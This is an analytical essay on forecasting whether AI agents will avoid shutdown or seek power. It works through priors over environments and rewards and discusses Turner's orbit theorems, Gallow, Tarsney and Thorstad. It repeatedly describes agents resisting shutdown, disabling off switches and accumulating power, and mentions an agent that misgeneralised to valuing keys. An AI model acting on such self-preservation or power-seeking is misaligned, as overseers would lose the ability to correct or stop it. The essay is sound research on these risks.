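Turner agrees with the calculation but not with Givoli's conclusion. If the observer carries the original reward prior over to the logged game, the two versions of *candy* always have the same reward and a very patient agent still waits with probability ⅔. The ½ appears only when the observer assumes that agents care which useless button they pressed. Such a reward function can single out any sequence of presses, so Turner thinks it correct to forecast no general tendency for these agents. He also notes that the log is odd because it keeps recording the agent's choices even after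 the agent has been destroyed. With an ordinary security camera, the robot's choices stop affecting the recording once the robot is gone, so the tree stops branching and the usual reasons for avoiding destruction apply.

Givoli's best reply is that a state already contains an implicit log whenever the past actions can be worked out from it. This is true of any deterministic environment whose dynamics can be run backwards, except where two actions have the same effect. It is also plausible if the state gives the position of every atom in an Earth-like world. Yet it would be strange to conclude that agents in such a world have no common reason to gain resources, since a sales chatbot that maximises customers' payments might do best by taking control of many computers, however regular the tree is. Givoli therefore wants to weight reward functions by how likely people are to encounter an AI that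 pursues them, which would favour simple ones.

Turner replied that his definitions already allow such a prior, but he doubted that it would restore the tendency, because many simple reward functions refer to past actions. Givoli answered that simple functions are a tiny share of the reward functions that refer to past actions. An arbitrary one needs a separate value for every history, or about a million values if the agent presses one of two buttons twenty times.

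Both views are partly right for a forecaster. Whether the agent's input includes a log is a fact about the agent, and the observer can assign it a probability. But a detailed state may hold a log that nobody intended, and then the forecast depends on whether the agent's reward varies with that log. If the observer assigns probability ε to the reward varying with it, and uses independent rewards in either case, a very patient agent waits with probability (1−ε) · ⅔ + ε · ½ = ⅔ − ε/6. With ε = 0.3, the forecast falls only from 0.667 to 0.617. It would be a mistake to set ε to 1 by accident, by putting independent rewards on the most detailed states available.

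### Candidate environments

The simplest prior over environments is a hand-made list with a probability for each entry. Anyone can inspect it and dispute the entries. But equal weights on a list are no more neutral than equal weights on states. If the list has one closed version of the waiting game and two open versions that differ only in carpet colour, equal weights make an open game twice as likely as a closed one.

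A list also gives probability 0 to whatever the observer forgot, and no later evidence can change that. One remedy is to set some probability aside for environments missing from the list. Suppose the observer gives 0.5 to the open waiting game, 0.4 to the closed one and 0.1 to anything else. An informed, very patient agent takes the candy with probability ⅓ in the open game and ½ in the closed one, so the two games together contribute 0.367 to the forecast. Nothing is known about how the agent behaves in other environments, so the overall probability of taking the candy lies between 0.367 and 0.467.

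The observer can draw the transition probabilities themselves at random instead of naming environments. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which is defined over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. For each state and action, it has a positive parameter αₓ for each possible next state x, and the density of the probabilities p is proportional to the product of pₓ^(αₓ−1) over all x. The expected probability of moving to x is αₓ divided by the sum of the parameters. If all the parameters equal 1, every list of probabilities has the same density. Parameters far below 1 make nearly deterministic moves likely, and large equal parameters make every next state about equally probable.

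This prior is convenient, but when all its parameters are positive, almost every environment drawn from it gives every transition a positive probability. An agent can then eventually get from any state to any other, so the best long-run average reward is the same from every starting point. An observer who uses this prior to forecast whether an agent will take an irreversible step has unintentionally ruled such steps out. To avoid this, the observer can first draw which transitions are possible and then draw their probabilities from Dirichlet distributions.

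A procedural generator is a program that builds environments by random rules, such as placing rooms and then connecting them with doors. It can produce walls, dead ends and long corridors, which independent draws for each state and action rarely do. Suppose a program puts one resting place behind *wait*, then keeps adding another for as long as a fair coin lands heads. The number n of resting places averages 2. A very patient, informed agent with independent uniform rewards waits with probability n/(n+1), as before. Averaged over the program's output, this probability is 2 − 2·ln 2, or 61.4%, whereas an observer who used the average n would forecast ⅔.

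The drawback of a generator is that its prior is hard to see. For example, a few lines of code for placing doors may determine how often an agent can reach a control room, even though nobody chose that probability. Before forecasting with a generator, the observer should therefore sample a batch of environments from it and count how often the features that matter to the forecast occur.

### Rewards that carry over between environments

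Listing a reward for each state may not make sense when there are several candidate environments. A reward for standing in room 14 of one building doesn't determine the rewards in another building with different rooms. This is less of a problem for an informed agent, because forecasting its behaviour requires only the reward distribution within each environment. But an uninformed agent has to compare the value of one policy across all the environments it considers possible, so its reward function must be defined in all of them. The observer also needs a common definition to use behaviour in one building as evidence about the same agent's goals in another.

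The usual solution is to describe every state by the same features. A function φ lists the features of a state, such as the number of parcels delivered and the charge left in the battery, and the reward is a weighted sum:

R(s) = Σₖ wₖ · φₖ(s).

The prior then covers the weights w, which stay the same from one environment to the next.

The choice of features strongly affects the forecast. Suppose that a very patient agent in the original waiting game cares only about sweetness and affection, with independent weights between 0 and 1. Candy and chocolate are equally sweet, and a hug provides affection. The agent has no reason to wait for chocolate when candy is available now, so it waits only if it values affection more than sweetness. This happens with probability ½, compared with ⅔ when each state's reward is drawn independently. If chocolate has a further feature, richness, with its own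 positive weight, then chocolate always beats candy and the agent almost certainly waits. If all three weights are instead uniform between −1 and 1, the agent takes the candy only when it dislikes richness and prefers sweetness to affection, so it waits with probability ¾.

Features also let the observer use what it knows about the contents of an unfamiliar state. In the waiting game with the dead end, an uninformed agent that considered the open and closed environments equally likely waited with probability 7/12, because the dead end was as likely as any other place to have a high reward. If agents care only about sweetness and affection and the dead end has neither, its reward is 0. Waiting is then best only if affection is worth at least twice as much as sweetness, and the probability of that is ¼.

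Orbit arguments can apply to features if we permute the feature weights instead of the rewards of states, but they need enough symmetry among the features. Suppose a robot's reward is a weighted sum of its two coordinates, and it ends at (−1, −1) if it goes left and at (1, 1) if it goes right. It goes right when the sum of the weights is positive. Exchanging the weights does not change their sum, so counting permutations doesn't show which direction is more likely. The observer has to judge how likely the sum is to be positive.

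### Priors over reward functions

The easiest prior to compute with is one in which rewards are independent and identically distributed across states or features. But it implies that learning how much an agent values one state provides no information about how much it values any other, which is hard to believe when two states are nearly identical.

A weaker assumption is that the prior stays the same when the rewards of different states are permuted. Independent, identically distributed rewards satisfy this assumption, as does a prior under which exactly one resting place, chosen at random, has reward 1 and the others have 0. In the original waiting game, a very patient agent waits with probability ⅔ under every prior that has this symmetry and rules out ties for the best resting place. When the environment is unknown, the forecast can differ between these priors. In the game with the dead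 end, the uninformed agent with even odds waits with probability 7/12 if rewards are independent and uniform. If there is a single rewarding place, the agent waits unless that place is *candy*, so the probability is ¾. If the rewards 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0 are assigned to the four places at random, the probability is 5/12, as shown in the previous section by counting assignments. Symmetry alone therefore does not determine whether this agent is more likely to wait or to take the candy.

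A simplicity prior of the kind that Givoli favours gives more weight to reward functions with short descriptions, commonly by making the weight of a k-bit description proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. The resulting probabilities depend on the language of the descriptions. Suppose that "sweet things" takes 3 bits, "hugs" 4, and "candy only" and "chocolate only" 5 each. After scaling, the probabilities of these goals are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. A very patient agent waits if it wants hugs or only chocolate, so the forecast probability of waiting is 3/8. If an equally short word for "whatever comes after waiting" replaces the one for sweet things, that probability becomes 7/8.

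The choice of programming language can decide the forecast when the likely goals all have short descriptions. Translating between two languages lengthens a description by at most the length of a fixed translator, which matters little for very long descriptions, but even ten extra bits reduce a goal's weight by a factor of 1,024. An observer should at least try several languages. If the forecast is computed by sampling, the observer can often do this by reweighting the samples already drawn.

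The observer can also start from what designers try to specify. Designers usually reward things they can measure, such as points in a game or parcels delivered, and hardly ever assign an unrelated number to every state. The prior might therefore give probability 0.7 to the stated objective and 0.3 to a broad distribution that covers mistakes. In the waiting game, a very patient agent told to collect sweet things takes the candy if it follows that objective. If the broad distribution makes rewards independent and uniform, the overall probability that the agent waits is 0.3 · ⅔ = 0.2. Nearly all the uncertainty in this forecast concerns the case where the agent's reward comes from the broad distribution, and the designers' documents don't help with that case.

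The joint prior should describe what the agent will maximise after training. The reward signal used in training is only evidence about this, because training may produce an agent that maximises something else, or nothing in particular.

### Gallow's random desires

Philosophers have used independent priors to examine instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same means. Nick Bostrom's list of such means includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow asks how likely a superintelligent agent called Sia would be to choose these means if her desires were random.

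Gallow gives each world, or possible way things could turn out, a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Under his prior, these numbers all have the same expected value, are distributed symmetrically around it, and are independent of one another. For some results he also assumes that they follow the same normal distribution. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected value.

Gallow mostly considers what he calls grand worlds, which specify the act Sia chose. Two different acts therefore can't lead to the same world, so Sia may have desires about the acts themselves. This resembles adding an action log to the state, although his decision trees need not branch evenly.

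His first probabilistic result is that Sia is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, whatever the two acts are, as long as their expected consequences differ. With more than two acts, though, some can be more likely than others to be best. If desires follow the same normal distribution, the expected value of act A has standard deviation

σ · √(Σ P_A(W)²),

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if Sia chooses A, and σ is the standard deviation of the value of a single world. An act with a certain outcome has the full spread σ. An act that divides its probability among many worlds has an expected value closer to the average, so it is less likely to be the best. Gallow concludes that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. In a choice among n acts with grand worlds, he also proves that each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, which is 25%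 for three acts.

The waiting game with the dead end illustrates this bias. An uninformed agent with even odds can take the candy, or wait and plan to choose either *chocolate* or *hug* if the choice is available. Each waiting plan leads to the dead end with probability ½. If the agent's values are normally distributed and it may care which plan brought it to the dead end, taking the candy is best with probability 36.6%, and each waiting plan with probability 31.7%. The candy's certainty makes it more likely to be best than either waiting plan alone, but the agent still waits in 63.4% of cases because there are two such plans.

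This second effect corresponds to Gallow's finding of another bias towards acts that allow more choices later. In his example, Sia is offered a long series of daily prizes, and each day she can take that day's prize or wait for the next. Only one plan takes the first prize, so she is very likely to wait on the first day. When asked about a case where this bias and the bias against chance favour different acts, Gallow said he did not know which would be stronger.

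He also finds a bias towards keeping one's current desires. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that she is certain to pick the first prize. Keeping them leaves two worlds open to her, and changing them leaves one. If the values of the three worlds are independent and identically distributed, she keeps her desires with probability ⅔.

None of this amounts to a general drive to survive or gain resources. For example, Sia might be offered a safe option that ends the game, or a round of Russian roulette after which, if she survives, she gets the same choice again. Gallow calculates that random desires make her much more likely to play, because playing opens up more later choices. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's view that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. He stresses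 that an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be improbable. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney makes his own assumptions about random utilities and regards resources, information and cognitive enhancement as ways of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals.

Critics have objected that what matters is how likely the best plan is to include a given step, and that Gallow's equal odds between any two acts do not measure this. The original waiting game supports their objection. A very patient agent with independent rewards is equally likely to prefer either of any two final states, but it waits with probability ⅔ because two of the three plans start with waiting. Gallow's own result about later choices works in the same way, so the objection limits what one can infer from the equal odds but does not refute his mathematics.

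Other critics object to the assumption of independence, since an agent would normally value similar worlds similarly. Dropping the assumption can change the forecast even in a case as small as the waiting game. If the agent does not care which plan brought it to the dead end, the two dead-end worlds always have the same value, and the probability that it takes the candy rises from 36.6% to 40.7%. Gallow replied to his critics that his account of rationality is standard expected utility theory. He thinks they should object to his distribution over desires instead, and say which distribution should replace it.

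Gallow does not put a prior on the decisions Sia might face, because he knows of no natural one. Some of his results hold for every decision, so they do not need a prior. But an observer who wants to forecast what an agent will do in an unknown environment has to choose one, even if it is not natural.

### When the environment and the reward are related

Multiplying a prior over environments by a prior over reward functions assumes that the environment and the reward function are independent. This assumption can change a forecast more than any of the details above.

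Consider an agent that disables its off switch exactly when two conditions hold: it can reach the switch, and its reward function is of a certain type T. Each condition has probability ½. If x is the probability that both hold, the joint prior must have this form:

| | Reward of type T | Reward of another type |
|---|---|---|
| Switch within reach | x | ½ − x |
| Switch out of reach | ½ − x | x |

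Independence gives x = ¼, but every value of x from 0 to ½ is consistent with the two stated probabilities. At x = 0, agents of type T never have access to the switch, so the observer can be sure that the switch is safe. At x = ½, agents of type T always have access, and half of all agents disable the switch.

If the two conditions have probabilities a and b, the probability of both lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). For a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the range is 0.7 to 0.8. Assuming independence can cause a much larger relative error when both conditions are rare. If each has probability 0.01, independence gives a joint probability of 0.0001, but the true value could be as high as 0.01.

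One reason to expect such a connection is that the same developers often choose both an agent's objective and where it will work. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that each condition holds with probability 0.1 for their agents and 0.9 for the careless developers' agents. Even if the conditions are independent within each group, the probability that both hold is ½ · 0.01 + ½ · 0.81 = 0.41. The correlation can also be negative. If developers who give their agents rewards of type T know the danger and usually lock the switch away, one group might have probabilities of 0.1 for access and 0.9 for type T, and the other 0.9 for access and 0.1 for type T. Each condition still has probability ½ overall, but the probability that both hold is now 0.09.

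The orbit theorems of Turner and colleagues allow exceptions, so they do not remove this problem. If developers adapt the rewards to the environment, the resulting prior may be an exception in every environment they use.

The relation can also affect what an uninformed agent believes, because an agent that shares the observer's joint prior can treat its own reward function as evidence about its environment. In the example with careful and careless developers, an agent of type T would assign probability 0.41/0.5 = 0.82 to its switch being within reach, before observing anything else. An agent of another type would assign 0.18.

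To build the relation into the prior, the observer can ask how likely a reward of type T is in an environment where the switch is within reach, and ask again for environments where it is not. If the two answers differ because of something specific, such as the developer, the purpose of the system or the way it was trained, that factor can become a variable c in the prior:

p(M, R) = Σ p(c) · p(M | c) · p(R | M, c).

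The observer then has to defend an explicit claim, for example about how many developers are careless, and can see how much the forecast changes if that claim is wrong.

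## Averaging over environments and reading the result

Once the observer has a joint prior, the forecast for an informed agent is an average over environments. Let P_M(a) be the optimality probability of action a in environment M, under the rewards that the observer expects in M. The overall probability that a is optimal is

P(a) = Σ p(M) · P_M(a).

Often the observer mainly wants to know which of two actions is likelier.

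### When a tendency survives the average

If a is more likely to be optimal than b in every candidate environment, it is also more likely on average, whatever the weights. This is because the margin P(a) − P(b) is the weighted average of the margins in the separate environments, and an average of positive numbers is positive. Similarly, if a is at least three times as likely as b in every environment, it is at least three times as likely overall. Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a comparison that holds in every group, can't occur here because it requires the two sides to have different weights, and the same p(M) applies to both actions.

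When the more likely action differs between environments, the forecast depends on how probable each environment is. Suppose the candidates are the original waiting game, where a very patient agent with independent uniform rewards waits with probability 2/3, and the version with a choice of three candy colours, where it waits with probability 2/5. If the original game has probability p, the overall probability of waiting is (2/3)p + (2/5)(1 − p), which exceeds 1/2 when p is above 3/8.

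By the same arithmetic, an observer can leave out some environments without changing which action is likelier overall. Suppose that a's probability of being optimal exceeds b's by at least d in every environment on the observer's list, and that the missing environments have total probability ε. In the worst case, b is certain to be the only optimal action in every missing environment. Even then, a is likelier overall if ε is below d/(1 + d). For d = ⅓, this means the missing environments must have a total probability below ¼.

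All of this requires an informed agent. In the earlier count with the rewards 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0, an uninformed agent took the candy more often than not, although candy led in neither environment.

Turner makes an argument of this kind about deactivation. Nobody writes down the exact MDP of a real task, but he points out that not knowing the model is no reason to think it violates the theorems. He argues that no reasonable model could have most agents agree to be deactivated if it represents deactivation as a single state. If he is right, the observer does not need to know the weights.

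The argument rests on a theorem by Turner and colleagues, which shows that an agent maximising average reward tends not to end up in any particular state where it could stay forever, as long as it can reach at least one other such state. If there are N reachable end states, including shutdown, and their rewards are independent, identically and continuously distributed, a very patient agent chooses shutdown with probability 1/N. If every candidate environment has at least ten such end states, the probability of shutdown averaged over environments is at most 1/10.

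The average depends heavily on the smallest environments. Suppose the observer gives probability 0.9 to an environment with 100 end states and 0.1 to one with only two. The agent accepts shutdown with probability 0.009 + 0.05 = 0.059, and most of that comes from the small environment.

Turner's argument therefore seems sound for informed agents with independent rewards, but the word "reasonable" includes several assumptions. The agent must be able to avoid shutdown, its inputs must represent shutdown as one state, and the reward prior must not favour shutdown. A developer who trains an agent to accept shutdown changes p(R | M) in the environments where that agent will work, and averaging over environments cannot determine whether the training succeeds.

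### Named states and structural events

An average over environments can hide a strong regularity if the observer asks about the wrong event. Suppose a very patient, informed agent chooses between actions a and b. In one environment, a leads to a choice among nine end states and b leads to a single end state. In the other, the outcomes of a and b are swapped. Both environments have the same ten end states, whose rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution.

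The best end state is equally likely to be any of the ten, so the agent takes a with probability 9/10 in the environment where a leads to nine of them, and 1/10 in the environment where it leads to one. If the two environments are equally likely, the forecast for a is ½. The agent still takes the branch with more end states with probability 9/10, because it does so in both environments, even though the forecast of ½ makes the observer appear to know nothing about what the agent will do. If the environment where a leads to nine end states instead has probability 0.7, the forecast for a is 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.66.

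| Event | Even odds | Odds of 0.7 to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes a | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Agent takes the branch with nine end states | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agent ends in one particular end state | 0.10 | 0.10 |

"Takes the branch with more end states" is a structural event, because the observer has to look at the environment to find out which action it refers to, whereas "takes a" and "ends in state 4" name an action or a state directly. To forecast a structural event, the observer uses the informed agent's formula for reaching a state x but, in each environment, replaces x with the set of states that count as the event there.

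"Stays active" is usually a structural event too. The left door may lead to the charging station in one building and to the switch that cuts the robot's power in another, so the structural forecast can be nearly certain even when the forecast for each door is close to ½. A manager who wants to know whether the robot will still be running tomorrow needs the structural forecast, while a guard who can lock only one door needs a forecast about the left door.

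The structural regularity disappears if the agent is uninformed about which branch is larger. At even odds, it then takes the larger branch exactly half of the time, whatever its rewards are. At odds of 0.7 to 0.3, it takes the larger branch with probability at most 0.7. A forecast that an agent will stay active therefore often depends on a claim about what the agent knows.

The observer should also define the event before working out the forecast, since otherwise almost any behaviour can count as keeping options open. Turner and colleagues' theory suggests, for example, that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer possibilities. This is reassuring for the vase, but the same tendency is worrying when it protects the agent from its operators. "Preserves options" covers both cases, so an observer who cares about shutdown should define the event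 as shutdown.

### Orbit counts across several environments

Turner and colleagues prove tendencies that hold for most reward priors in one environment at a time. These tendencies extend to an average over environments if the same exchange of states works in every environment and the rewards are independent of the environment.

To see why, call the exchange φ. In each environment, φ turns every long-run outcome available through b into one available through a, and leaves the outcomes of any other actions alone. Let φR be the reward function R after the exchange. In each environment:

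- Action a is worth at least as much under φR as b was under R, because a gives access to the exchanged versions of everything b offered.
- Action b is worth at most as much under φR as a was under R, for the same reason.
- So if b was optimal under R, a is optimal under φR, and if b is optimal under φR, a was optimal under R.

For a reward prior D, let m_M(D) be the optimality probability of a minus that of b in environment M. The last point implies that m_M(φD) ≥ −m_M(D). Multiplying by p(M) and adding up gives

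Σ p(M) · m_M(φD) ≥ −Σ p(M) · m_M(D).

If b leads on average under D, the right side is positive, so a leads on average under φD. Since φ sends different priors to different priors, each member of the orbit that favours b has its own partner that favours a. At least as many members therefore favour a as favour b.

Independence means that the same prior D appears in every environment, so there is only one orbit to count. If the reward prior differs between environments, the inequality still holds when we apply φ to all the conditional priors at once. But the count is then over versions of the whole joint prior, so it does not cover the case where a developer changes the rewards in one environment and not in the others.

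Shutdown is a favourable case. If every candidate building has the same shutdown state and a lobby where the robot could stay forever, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and the lobby works in all of them, even though the buildings have different numbers of rooms.

When different environments need different exchanges, the proof fails. Suppose an orbit has three members, and that a leads b by these margins, in percentage points:

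- environment 1: 5, −1, 0
- environment 2: 5, 0, −1
- sum: 10, −1, −1

In each environment, one member favours a, one favours b and one favours neither, so at least as many members favour a as favour b. In the sum, one member favours a and two favour b. The first environment pairs the second member with the first, and the second environment pairs the third member with the first, so the two members that favour b in the sum share one partner. These figures show that the step in the proof fails, but they do not come from an actual environment.

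A variant of the waiting game does produce such a reversal. The candy is red, green or blue with probability ⅓ each, depending on the environment, and each colour is a separate state. Waiting always leads to a choice between *chocolate* and *hug*. The agent knows which colour is on offer and maximises average reward. A reward function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to all others has an orbit of seven members, one each for *start*, *wait*, *chocolate*, *hug* and the three colours.

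In each environment, the agent prefers waiting under two members, prefers candy under one, and is indifferent under four. In the average, it still prefers waiting under the members that reward *chocolate* or *hug*. But it now prefers candy under all three members that reward a colour, because each makes candy strictly better in one environment and leaves the agent indifferent in the other two. The count is therefore three to two for candy in the average, even though it is two to one for waiting in every environment.

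This could not happen with only two colours, because exchanging red with *chocolate* and green with *hug* would work in both environments. A third colour has nothing left to be exchanged with.

Turner and colleagues mention a related limit within a single environment. Their theorems might show that most members of an orbit give state x less POWER than y, and that most give y less POWER than z. It does not follow that both statements hold for most members, because the two majorities may differ.

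### Why a count is not yet a probability

In the three-colour game, three members favour candy and only two favour waiting, but the agent can still be more likely to wait. If each of the seven states is equally likely to be the rewarded one and the agent breaks ties with a fair coin, it waits with probability 4/7. This differs from the count because the count does not include the size of each margin. The members that reward *chocolate* or *hug* make the agent wait in every environment, while those that reward a colour give candy a lead of only ⅓.

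A probability also needs weights for the members. The weights are equal if the prior stays the same when the rewards are permuted, but an observer who knows something about the designers will seldom have such a prior. In the original waiting game, exchanging rewards gave every reward function that favours candy two partners that favour waiting. Suppose each partner is at least r times as probable as the original. A very patient agent then waits with probability at least

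2r / (1 + 2r).

The bound is the familiar ⅔ when r = 1, but it falls to ½ when r = ½ and to ⅙ when r = 0.1. With n non-overlapping exchanges instead of two, the bound is nr/(1 + nr), so a large number of exchanges makes a tendency probable only if r does not shrink as fast as n grows.

Turner argues that r cannot be extremely small under a simplicity prior. A program that computes a reward function and then exchanges two states is only slightly longer than a program for the original. If the exchange takes k extra bits, r is at least about 2⁻ᵏ. He calls this bound weak, and for k = 10 it guarantees only a 0.2% chance of waiting. He expects the true probability to be much higher, since many exchanges would work and some of the resulting reward functions have short programs of their own. That is a plausible judgement about the prior, but it does not follow from the count.

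### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad argues that the theorems do not support the claim that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity, and the gap between counts and probabilities is central to this critique. Thorstad's earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raised five challenges to Turner and colleagues' theory and to a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent allocates resources among regions. The 2026 paper concentrates on Turner and colleagues' theory and raises three.

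Something can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others. An argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

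The reward function covers everything the agent cares about, so an optimal policy already reflects the trade-off between the proceeds of the robbery and the harm. But the observer still needs to know how likely the reward function is to penalize the harm. The orbit theorems don't determine this probability, because a reward function's orbit includes versions that swap the rewards for harming and helping people.

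Thorstad calls his first challenge premise shifting. The theorems suggest that an agent will avoid shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe requires the agent to seek control over humanity. Turner and colleagues connect the two with a conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad points out that POWER in their sense is also compatible with an agent that puts itself in the best position to save whales. His objection leaves the forecast of shutdown avoidance intact but limits what an observer can infer from it. To forecast disempowerment, an observer has to include people and their possible actions in the environment and compute the probability that those people are disempowered.

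In the second challenge, designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If defenders of the theorems accept this, there seems to be an easy way to make agents harmless. If they instead say that a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states about equally, Thorstad argues that they have given up the counting argument that made shutdown look unlikely.

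The size of the effect depends on how rewards vary within Dreamland. Suppose there are nine active end states and 90 Dreamland states, and the agent can remain in any of them. If all 99 rewards are independent, a very patient agent enters Dreamland with probability 90/99, or 91%. If all dream states share one reward, the probability is 1/10, the same as for a single shutdown state. If the observer considers the two cases equally likely, the overall probability is 50.5%. Taking the branch with more end states now means giving up all activity outside Dreamland, so the observer can no longer infer from that choice whether the agent stays active.

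Turner's position on encodings suggests he could reply by accepting that agents would tend to enter Dreamland, as he accepted the similar conclusion about Pac-Man's game-over screen. Whether designers could build an agent that cares which sheep it counts is then a practical question. An observer can answer the other half of the dilemma by counting independently varying rewards instead of states. The observer can then treat Dreamland as one such reward and the nine active outcomes as nine, but needs a reason for the difference, because if the active outcomes also shared a single reward, the agent would enter Dreamland with probability ½. Thorstad is right that this reason cannot come from the shape of the state graph.

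Thorstad's third challenge is that permuted reward functions are motivationally inert. An agent acts on the values it has, so permuted versions matter only if the agent could easily have had them instead. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. A permutation can swap these values, but a slightly different upbringing would not plausibly have done so. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 permutations, 18 of which make some crime the best option, but the longer list does not make him more likely to commit a crime.

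The bound nr/(1 + nr) makes the objection precise. If three exchanges turn a crime into the best option, and each exchanged version is at least a thousandth as probable as the original, the bound guarantees only a 0.3% chance of a crime. Thorstad thinks r is small for advanced AI as well, since such systems learn values with some competence from reasonably well-chosen training data. He reports asking GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a bad plan when someone describes it, but is much weaker evidence about what a system would do when nobody asks it about the plan.

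Thorstad discusses several errors in training. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys themselves. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that failures of this kind will grow into catastrophic ones, particularly in systems trained on much broader data. The example suggests that errors follow patterns in training. Keys and chests had appeared together, so the agent was likely to value keys by mistake, and most other permutations were very unlikely. A realistic prior would put most of its weight on a few such mistakes, and might make a structural event either more or less likely than the count suggests.

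Turner and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They say we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only when we have no prior information, and they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one. They add that it may still be hard to specify members of an orbit that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner and Tadepalli's later work on retargetable decision-makers drops the assumption of optimality and requires only that changing an agent's parameters can redirect its choices, so it applies to some training procedures. This partly answers the complaint that the original model leaves out training, but the new results still count parameter settings, so they do not determine r.

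### When options can be ranked by power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique and to Gallow by proposing a more general formal account. An agent moves through a finite decision tree with choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three possible outcomes. It maximises expected utility, and the observer does not know its utility function. Tarsney expresses this ignorance through three conditions on the prior:

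- Permuting the utilities of the outcomes does not change how likely they are.
- Every region of possible utility functions has some probability.
- The agent has probability 0 of valuing all outcomes equally.

The first condition gives all members of an orbit the same weight, so r equals 1 and counts can be read as probabilities. Tarsney does not require the utilities to be independent or uniformly distributed, and he does not claim that real AI systems will have random utilities. His results describe a default tendency, and whether training removes it is a separate question.

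An option's power depends on the set of lotteries the agent can obtain after choosing it. Tarsney compares these sets in four ways and proves results about how a random agent, which breaks ties at random, chooses between two options.

| Option x gives more power than option y if | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|
| x offers every lottery that y offers, and others | x is likelier than y |
| every lottery that y offers lies in the interior of the set that x offers | x with probability 1 |
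| x offers every lottery that y offers, and others, after outcomes are relabelled | x is at least as likely as y |
| after relabelling, every lottery that y offers lies in the interior of the set that x offers | x is likelier than y |

A lottery is in the interior of a set if the agent could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other and remain in the set. An agent that is not indifferent always wants to make at least one of these shifts, so it is certain to prefer the larger set when no relabelling is needed.

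If one branch offers a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries plus extra ones, agents may still be no more likely to choose it. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes the probabilities ½, ⅓ and ⅙. Going down allows a choice between (⅓, ½, ⅙) and (⅙, ⅔, ⅙). The first of these is the upper lottery with the first two outcomes swapped, so the lower branch offers a copy of the upper lottery and one more. Yet an agent goes down only if it prefers the second outcome to the first, a preference that has probability ½. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have gone down without it.

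With some idealisation, survival fits the comparison by inclusion. A surviving agent could do nothing and get the same lottery over outcomes as if it had been destroyed, so survival removes no lottery and usually adds some. Free information also fits, because the agent can ignore what it learns. If one position is more powerful than another in the sense that the interior of its set of lotteries contains all of the other's lotteries, every agent that is not indifferent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position.

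These results also extend to averages over environments more easily than orbit counts do. Under a permutation-symmetric prior, the margin in favour of the more powerful option is non-negative in every environment, so the average margin is non-negative too, even if each environment needs a different relabelling. This is why the agent in the three-colour game still waits with probability 4/7. If the more powerful option is a different action in each environment, the observer can forecast that an informed agent will choose greater power, but not which action it will take. The symmetry has to hold within each environment, so the result can still fail if environments and rewards are correlated.

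These four ways of ranking options leave many pairs unranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can predict choices under all the priors he allows. In his construction with four outcomes, for example, the left branch lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives the other three probability ⅓ each. The right branch lets it raise one outcome's probability to ½ and leaves the other three at ⅙ each.

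An agent that is easy to please, valuing one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1, wants to avoid the worst outcome. It goes left because it can guarantee itself 1 there but only 5/6 on the right. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, wants to raise its chance of the best outcome, so it goes right, where it gets ½ instead of ⅓. If the observer thinks the agent is easy to please with probability λ and otherwise hard to please, the observer's probability that it goes left is also λ. A prior over only these two kinds of utility function does not satisfy Tarsney's second condition, but priors that do satisfy it can come arbitrarily close to this one.

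The observer therefore needs to know something about the distribution of utilities even when it treats all outcomes alike. Averaging over environments does not remove this need. If the left branch is more powerful in one environment and the two branches are unranked in another, the forecast may still depend on λ.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No alternative can have a higher expected utility, whatever the agent's goals. Near-absolute power is almost as good. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can bring about any outcome with probability at least 0.99, its expected utility is at most 0.01 lower than with absolute power. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little if AI systems will live among many other agents that can resist them, where seeking power is risky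 and rules out some desirable lives.

He leaves open how often a random agent would take a gamble on power with a low chance of success, but a simple case gives a rough idea. Suppose there are very many outcomes, with independent utilities uniform between 0 and 1. An informed agent can accept one particular outcome, with utility X, or attempt to gain absolute power. The attempt succeeds with probability s, and success is worth almost 1. If failure leads to another particular outcome, with utility F, the agent makes the attempt when s + (1−s)F exceeds X, which happens with probability (1+s)/2. If failure always leads to the agent's worst outcome, the probability falls to s.

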